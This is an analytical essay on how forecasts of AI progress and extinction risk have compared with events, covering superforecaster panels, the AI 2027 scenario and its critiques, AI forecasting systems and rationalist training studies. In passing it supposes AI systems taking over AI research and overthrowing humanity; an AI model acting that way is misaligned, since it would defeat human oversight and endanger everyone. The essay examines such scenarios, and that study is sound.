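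Narayanan and Kapoor answer this kind of argument with the example of Lina Khan, who, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They take this as evidence that officials can't interpret such numbers. But listeners were startled only because Khan gave a number. If she had just said she was optimistic, nobody would have learned how much danger she had in mind.

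Hickman also thinks forecasts are useful where reference classes are weak. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of a crowd responding to news faster than commentators did, but the forecasters could watch troops gathering at a border and learned the answer within three months.

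A government that ignores all the estimates still has to act or not act, and leaving AI companies alone is also a choice. Sometimes a rough figure is enough to make it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster, and that people would value avoiding the disaster at $100 trillion. The rule is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above

$10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%

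The median superforecaster and the median AI expert would both support it. A rule with the same effect that cost $1 trillion would be justified only if the probability were above 10%. Both medians are below that, but the worried group in the follow-up study would still support the rule. So the dispute over the number matters most for expensive measures, such as a halt to AI development, which are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor most want to prevent. A range would show this better than a single credence.

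Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because people can make the loss as large as they like. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live can justify almost any measure with a tiny probability, much as Pascal argued that even a slight chance of heaven was reason enough to believe in God. The calculation also assumes that the rule would remove a tenth of the risk. That figure may be as hard to defend as the probability, and the rule could even increase the risk.

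The same uncertainty affects the two critics' own advice. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. Several of their readers asked how they could know. If nobody can defend a figure of 10%, nobody can defend one close to zero either. The critics also come close to giving a figure themselves when they say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high for anyone they would call an optimist, which puts their threshold for optimism at around 0.015%.

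Another reader raised a problem with using these numbers in policy. An astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to stop it, and climate scientists can compare a policy with a world that makes no effort to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product. Each estimate therefore includes a guess about what companies and governments will do. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the follow-up study, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger. If officials took the lower estimates as a reason to stop paying attention, those estimates would no longer apply.

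## How forecasts of AI have compared with events

Forecasters have made many predictions about AI with specific dates, and a good number of those dates have passed, although nobody can yet score estimates of extinction risk. Most forecasters expected AI capabilities to advance more slowly than they have. Superforecasters were usually further off than AI experts, and people who extrapolated recent trends generally did better.

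### Panels of superforecasters and experts

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast AI's scores on standard tests as well as the risk of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group of participants had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| What happened by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
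|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be, because a general improvement in AI raises scores on every test. But the superforecasters gave the lower probability each time, and 2.3% is low enough that even one miss counts against their forecasts.

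Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, where either rule works well.

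The superforecasters' trouble with AI may come partly from their experience with short-term questions. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that people who forecast over short periods learn that things usually change more slowly than people expect. Assuming slow change improves their scores on next year's elections but could mislead them about a technology over five or ten years.

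The institute has since set up a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looked, but AI still reached the median expert's 2030 figure about five years early.

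By spring 2026 the panel expected AI to matter more than it had expected nine months earlier, but it still put artificial general intelligence (AGI) decades away. AGI here means a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming AGI comes before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

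Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016, 352 AI scientists estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their estimates and judged them about right overall.

### The Millennium problems

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve such a problem.

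OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came 21 months after the survey. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

A median of 2054 still allows some chance of success in 2026, but forecasts that gave probabilities were also low. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and had expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. The median expert on the institute's panel came closer, giving AI a 60% chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

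In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, noted that the seven problems had been around for an average of about 100 years and that only one had been solved. That is one solution in 700 problem-years. If the remaining six were solved at the same rate, the chance of a solution in the five years to 2030 would be about 4%.

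Mayland instead put the chance that AI would solve one by 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's median. He had given weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and he also allowed that problems people find extremely hard might be easier for a machine. The base rate, though accurate for human mathematicians, was a poor guide to what AI would do.

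For 2027, however, he gave only 2%. The panel's question required the Clay Institute to recognise the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before doing so. Neither of the 2026 proofs can therefore count before late 2028, and Mayland's 2% should earn him an excellent score. Forecasters are right to attend to the exact terms of a question, but anyone using such a forecast to learn what AI will be able to do in 2027 would have been badly misled.

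Todd found that other forecasts had also been too low. In August 2025 he had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

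He chose which predictions to compare, and the cautious forecasters were right on some questions. Most of them expected AI to have no large effect on employment or total economic output by now, and it hasn't had one.

### Predictions by rationalists

Yudkowsky's first dated predictions failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected that between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, his small institute would build an AI that surpassed people. He has since rejected much of what he believed in those years.

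He also misjudged the method that produced today's systems. In 2008 he criticised people who presented neural networks as the solution to the failures of earlier AI, arguing that neural networks had not produced real intelligence either. In 2023 he acknowledged that this approach had gone further with GPT-4 than he had expected.

Yudkowsky did better on the mathematics olympiad. In a debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that began in 2021, he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, while Christiano gave less than 8%. Both were well above the superforecasters' 2.3%. But Yudkowsky has made few such predictions that can be scored, and his most important claims have no dates.

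Daniel Kokotajlo's record is much easier to check. At a weekend workshop in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year description of the future. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists what Kokotajlo got right. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to reason by writing notes to themselves, and then to act as agents and work in teams. He expected AI companies to be earning enough by 2023 to recover the cost of training runs of more than $100 million. His estimate of the computation used in the largest training run of 2024 was close. He also expected chatbots to talk about their feelings, and companies to control what the chatbots said.

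One forecaster's success could be luck, so it helps to look at a larger group with similar views. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the year-end results.

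| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
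| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

AI enthusiasts who were surveyed about a single year's progress forecast benchmark scores well. Even they underestimated AI revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was several months old. They also overestimated how much more worried the public would become. These forecasts covered only one year, though, and respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

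### Grading AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Both can be true because a forecaster can give 2027 more probability than any other year and still put more than half of the total on later years.

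Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress during 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%. At that pace, something the scenario expected after nine months takes a year.

Results for individual predictions varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% figure by averaging over categories, but a simple average over individual predictions gives 75%. They were grading their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

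*AI 2027* was a third too fast, which is good by the standards of this field, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. But the grades so far cover only the early part of its story, in which AI companies earn more money and their models get better at programming, and not the later part, in which AI takes over AI research and then takes over the world.

### A curve that reaches infinity

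*AI 2027* came with a mathematical model of when AI would be able to do the work of the best programmers, but faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model used a measure devised by the nonprofit METR, called the 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that an AI completes 80% of the time. This version estimated how fast the horizon was growing and calculated when it would be long enough for AI to do the programmers' work.

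titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, found that one assumption had produced much of the result. The model began with a horizon of 15 minutes that took 4.5 months to double. In one version the doubling time stayed constant. In another, to which the forecasters gave similar weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings, however large, is then less than

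4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length. Lifland thought an AI would need a horizon of about ten years to replace the best programmers. The table shows how long it would take to reach that horizon under the central estimates, counting a year as 2,000 working hours. It also shows how long it would take if today's AI could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds.

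| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

Making the AI 60 billion times worse delays its success by only about eight months on the accelerating curve. A Reddit user entered 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation, which mixes both curves and varies the estimates, and the most likely date was still mid-2026. The model also treated the 10% figure as certain, although it determines when the curve reaches infinity. At 5%, that would take 90 months instead of 45.

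titotal, a computational physicist, accepts that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation for a short time but found no good evidence for this one. The forecasters had suggested that moving from one-month tasks to two-month tasks requires less new skill than moving from one day to two. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer worked examples of long projects.

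In their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters admitted some errors and paid titotal and another critic $500 each. The corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of success by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. But the forecasters defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They also argued that a very long project mostly requires planning and noticing mistakes, and that an AI that can do this for one long project can probably do it for a longer one.

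The argument about infinity is sound, but it only shows that growth must speed up at some point before AI surpasses people at everything. It doesn't show that growth had begun to speed up by 2025, or that 10% was the right figure. The forecasters also argued more generally that the alternative to a flawed model is unaided intuition, and that people have to plan either way. This is a good reason to build such a model, but a weaker reason to publish precise-looking charts from one whose most important number was a guess.

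### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The forecasters, who call themselves the AI Futures Project, had already moved their dates later by the time they replaced the model at the end of 2025. They now focused on what they call an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median date for this changed as follows during 2026.

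| Forecast made | Median date for an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the change in April. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him, and he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the trend is steady, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

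People with the same data and the same model could still disagree by years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave median dates of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

In November they moved much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously expected it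 soonest, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

If METR's estimate is right, the group best known for aggressive forecasts was again too cautious. But METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration, and the low end of that range would fit the August model much better. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they have not yet worked out why their model was wrong.

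### Extending a line on a logarithmic scale

The successful forecasts mostly came from the simple method of extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale and accepting the answer. On this scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced and anything that doubles at a steady rate makes a straight line.

METR's time horizons provide an example. On 20 April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what it would be at the end of the year, 8.4 months later. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Since 2024 it had doubled about every four. At the faster rate, the final figure is

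1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) = 6.4 hours

Someone who thinks in terms of additions would get a very different answer. If the horizon had been doubling every four months, then 8.4 months before the survey it was about 0.35 hours, and it had since grown by 1.15 hours.

| Method | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add another 1.15 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Double every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| Double every four months | 6.4 hours |

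The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, in line with the older, slower trend. On 8 May METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Even the faster trend had implied only 1.7 hours by that day. Todd's prediction of six hours for the end of the year still seemed on course in October.

Todd traces his own earlier mistakes to two habits that this example illustrates. He couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he chose figures halfway between the two trends. He also didn't appreciate that, for an AI improving exponentially, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a gain of only two more points next year will see a score of 4% after a year of work as a failure.

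Nardo thinks some forecasters beat the rest "simply by taking log-linear graphs seriously even if they sound sci-fi". Many people check a forecast by asking whether the world it describes seems plausible. This usually improves forecasts, since most strange predictions are false, but with AI it led people to reject correct forecasts because they were strange.

Forecasters who extend trends still have to judge which trend to extend and when it will stop. Those on Metaculus underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and other indirect measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that no company had carried out a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 a year earlier, though they were very unsure. Forecasts based on trends therefore need wide ranges, which people find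 difficult to give. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answers to questions about AI. Carlini (2025) points out in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* that the ranges for one question were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be.

### Real work and politics

A trend line can also be based on the wrong measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own staff's work. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either. For the most advanced models on 1 September,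 the projection was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure implies about 12 minutes.

Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. This is a strong reason not to read a 20-hour horizon as the ability to do any 20-hour job, but it affects forecast dates less than the large ratios suggest. If the horizon for real work were always 33 times shorter, it would be about five doublings behind, or 20 months at one doubling every four months.

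Naam's case therefore depends more on his claim that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did, but that is only four months at one company. The AI Futures Project's new dates are based mainly on Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures and required METR to remove some of the evidence from its report. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be well ahead, in which case he and the AI Futures Project could both be right. Customers have also paid far more for AI than almost anyone expected, which fits poorly with the idea that it is much less useful than forecasters assumed.

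Politics and culture have been harder to forecast than technology. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo expected a large increase in AI propaganda, an internet divided into ideological territories, and chatbots that shifted people's political opinions. He has said he was mostly wrong about the propaganda and probably wrong about the persuasion, and the internet did not divide in that way. *AI 2027* had China bring together its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

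Nardo concludes that forecasters with excellent records are losing their advantage, because events depend increasingly on whether the United States and China negotiate, how voters respond to lost jobs and who influences the president. Forecasters can't predict these by extending a trend. Nardo's sample of political predictions is small and comes largely from one person, but the AI Digest survey, whose respondents overestimated public concern, is consistent with this conclusion.

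### From capabilities to extinction

People who predicted AI's abilities well have earned some trust about its abilities over the next few years, but not necessarily about whether it will cause extinction. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow humanity will exist by 2050, and a 5% chance that it would then do so, which makes 1% overall. If rapid progress persuades this person that such AI is certain to arrive by then, the total rises to 5%. Anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress should therefore raise it. But benchmark scores give no reason to change the 5% chance that such AI would overthrow humanity, which depends on what goals training gives AI systems and how well people can control them.

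The limited record supports this. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risks. Even if accuracy about capabilities did carry over to judgments about risk, it would be hard to say which side it favoured. Kokotajlo thinks the danger is extreme, while the company leaders who did so well in Todd's comparison are still building the systems that Yudkowsky wants banned.

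### AI forecasters

Forecasting is one of the AI abilities that people underestimated. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI models and people on real events. Gardner (2026), in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, noted that if the line on ForecastBench's chart were extended, AI would match superforecasters around December 2026.

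It happened slightly sooner. In July the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, meaning its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he changed his mind after writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By 2026 he was working with a company that makes AI forecasters.

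Most of these systems are ordinary models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides them through a long process of research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports one founder's claim that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The public tournaments are better evidence, because founders have an interest in telling such stories and those whose systems lost money are less likely to tell theirs.

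AI forecasters make the same mistake about AI as people do. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the best human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Alexander calls AI an anomaly, a field where methods that work everywhere else seem to fail, though some of the experts he consulted don't think there is a problem. If AI forecasters have learned from the past that dramatic change is rare, we would expect them to share the superforecasters' habit of predicting little change.

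AI forecasters also have trouble with conditional questions, the kind that matter most for policy. An official considering a pause in AI development, for example, wants to know how the risk would differ with and without one. About a year earlier, the institute tested AI forecasters on such questions, and they did much worse than on ordinary ones. Experts expect them to improve gradually.

A good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If a governing party loses an election because the economy is already weak, its opponents' victory will predict a weak economy without causing one. Nobody can rerun a real election to see what would have happened if the other side had won. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again.

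## Whether training and community improve judgement

Some of AI forecasters' success comes from programs that guide an ordinary model through careful research. Rationalists have long believed that people can also learn to judge better by following good procedures, and that a community of such people will catch mistakes its members would miss alone. A large randomised experiment supports the belief about training, at least for questions about world politics.

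### Forty-five minutes of training

In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which produced the best forecasts in both of the first two years and ran experiments on its own volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to receive about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training, most of which a rationalist workshop could have used, taught people to look for reference classes, average estimates from several sources, and beware of overconfidence, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect.

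The project used a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives the likelier answer a probability of p on every question can expect a score of

2p(1 − p)

The table shows how sure, by this formula, such a forecaster would have to be to earn each group's score. The scores are for second-year forecasts made halfway through the time each question was open.

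| Forecasters | Average score | Equivalent certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 | 73% |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 | 76% |
| In a team, untrained | 0.32 | 80% |
| In a team, trained | 0.28 | 83% |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 | 89% |

Training improved the scores of people working alone by about 8%, while joining a team improved untrained people's scores by 18%. But in that year's teams, trained members did slightly worse than untrained ones in a question's first week and equally well in its last week.

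Superforecasters did best by far, but they were chosen for being in the top 2% in the first year. They also worked with one another and made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Their scores reflect talent, teammates and effort as well as method.

The project repeated the training experiment for two more years. In each of the four years, trained people who worked alone beat untrained ones by 6% to 12%. In the final year, trained forecasters also ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used. Forecasts that drew on similar past cases were more accurate than the rest, while the lessons on political science made no clear difference.

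A short course can improve judgement for months, which is more than many psychologists would have expected. But the forecasting questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and volunteers could see their scores. The most useful lesson was to find similar past cases, and people who estimate the risk from AI disagree about which past cases are similar.

### What workshops change

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) offers much longer training, in four-day workshops. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* surveyed people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015, once just before the workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second.

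They had become somewhat happier, more conscientious and more satisfied with their work. Their self-reported approach to projects improved the most, by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 67th percentile of the original group. Their incomes and working hours hadn't changed.

The survey also tested for a few reasoning errors. In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34% got this right, and afterwards 43% did. To avoid practice effects, CFAR gave the puzzle to half the participants before and the other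 half after, so each group had only about 60 people. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 450 in each.

Keys acknowledges other weaknesses in the study. It had no control group, because that would have meant turning away willing participants for a year. Nearly all the measures were self-reports, and some asked about habits the workshop had just recommended, such as planning for obstacles. People who signed up when they felt stuck might have recovered anyway. Participants who waited longer between surveys had not improved more, which is evidence against the idea that they were simply maturing. The study is mild evidence that workshops help people run their lives, but hardly any evidence that they help people judge claims about AI, because it did not focus on whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

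### Testing the readers of LessWrong

LessWrong's 2014 survey included ten general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is densest, and respondents rated how sure they were of each answer. The 1,141 people who completed this part expected to get 4.79 right on average and got 4.40. Those who had read the Sequences expected 4.69 and got 4.46. The 91 who had attended a full CFAR workshop expected 4.42 and got 4.27, so they scored no higher than the others but estimated their scores more accurately.

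The workshop group's small overconfidence may not be due to training. The 260 people with the highest scores on intelligence or college entrance tests were overconfident by the same amount, and able or modest people may be more likely to attend workshops in the first place. There were also only ten questions, so a single question could affect the results considerably. Only 7% of respondents could name the best-selling video game, although on average they gave their answers a 22% chance of being right. Without that question, the site's most established contributors were almost perfectly calibrated.

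The 2024 survey included a consistency test based on the Dutch book argument. In four separate places, respondents valued one thing in terms of another, including IQ points in dollars and a month of LessWrong in months of using AI chatbots. The comparisons formed a loop, so a consistent person's four exchange rates would multiply to 1. Respondents did badly as a group. Some blamed the wording, and others said that five extra IQ points need not be worth five times as much as one. These are fair excuses, but they apply equally to other people who fail tests of coherence.

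*2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* proposed making the census a yearly evaluation of the whole rationalist project. The organiser thought it made no sense to call someone an excellent rationalist if they do badly on every attempt to measure the skill. But a survey can't separate what people learned from what they were already like, and the community has never tested its own methods with an experiment as good as the Good Judgment Project's.

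Scott Alexander doubted the value of LessWrong's advanced techniques as early as 2009. *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* distinguished them from the ordinary good sense of an educated sceptic, which he thought had large benefits. He found little evidence that the advanced techniques made people more successful. Few successful people had studied them, and when he asked readers for practical benefits, most described a feeling of clarity. He suspected that people fail more often because they don't act on what they know than because they reason badly. Later evidence fits his view rather well. Forty-five minutes of basic lessons produced a measurable gain, and nobody has shown that years of further study add much.

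### Seeing other people's biases

Learning about biases may not be enough to make people notice their own. In 2012 the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several biases to students and asked how prone they and other people were to each. Students tended to think others were more prone, a pattern psychologists call the bias blind spot. More able and more reflective students had slightly larger blind spots. They were no more justified in this than other students, because the size of a student's blind spot had little to do with their scores on tests of the biases themselves.

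*The New Yorker* reported the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". On LessWrong, a contributor to *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* checked the paper and found that the magazine had misread it. West and his colleagues say that most biases are weaker in people of greater ability, and that the blind spot was an exception.

The effect may be small. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, point out that a 2015 study found no link with verbal test scores and a slight link in the opposite direction with mathematics scores. They also suspect that the usual questions create some of the effect. An experimenter who tells participants that people show a certain bias has practically told them how to rate the average person, but not how to rate themselves. In their first experiment, with 653 adults, 74% rated others above the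 middle of the scale and 50% rated themselves above it. Participants' ratings of themselves also varied more, as expected if the description constrained only their ratings of others.

Even on this more generous reading, intelligence doesn't protect people from the blind spot. Yudkowsky had warned of a related danger in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007). Someone who learns a list of fallacies can use it to dismiss every argument they dislike without questioning their own opinions. If people see bias more easily in others, the obvious remedy is to have others check their thinking, as the argumentative theory of reasoning would also suggest, but this works only if the others don't share the bias.

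### Who joins and who leaves

Critics doubt that the rationalist community meets this condition when the subject is AI, partly because of how people come to join it. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes an account of CFAR's origins in which Yudkowsky found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who worked at his institute, volunteered to work out how to overcome this. An organisation with this history will be tempted to treat agreement about AI as a sign that its teaching has worked.

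In a sceptical essay about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, the forecaster Nuño Sempere quotes a CFAR co-founder who had left the organisation. The co-founder said its workshops had a mostly hidden aim of making people afraid of AI and perhaps recruiting them. This is one former insider's account, and Sempere's own experience was mainly at a related camp for young people, which separated from CFAR after 2019. He warns readers not to generalise too far from that experience. He also notices that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to become more worried about AI. They may have met better arguments there, but taking people away from their usual surroundings also makes them more receptive to new ideas, including false ones.

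Selection can produce agreement in a group without any pressure to conform. Suppose 1,000 thoughtful people read the case for AI catastrophe, 50 find it convincing, and those 50 start a forum. A visitor will find that everyone there agrees, but would find the same if 600 had been convinced. The useful figure is the share of all readers who were convinced, and the forum has no record of the readers who weren't.

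When people leave, the community also loses their objections. A member of Sempere's forecasting group compares this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders far outnumber full-time opponents. The defenders have an answer to every common objection, so their case looks stronger than it might if equally able people had spent years arguing against it. Similarly, someone who thinks the risk from AI is one in a million is unlikely to spend a career arguing that the risk is so low.

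Sempere adds that newcomers often have different reasons for doubt, and an advocate can answer each person's reason separately. Nobody then weighs all the doubts together. If ten independent objections each still have a 10% chance of being right after the advocate has replied, there is a 65% chance that at least one is right.

### Founders, jargon and outsiders

A hundred people who trust the same essay provide little more evidence than its author does. Sempere describes pressure among his friends to accept Nate Soares's objection to multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six stages. His friends spoke as if a blog post had settled the matter. Sempere thought Soares might be right, but he also wanted to give some weight to the possibility that disaster requires several things to happen. LessWrong's voting system can strengthen this kind of deference, because established members' votes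 count for more.

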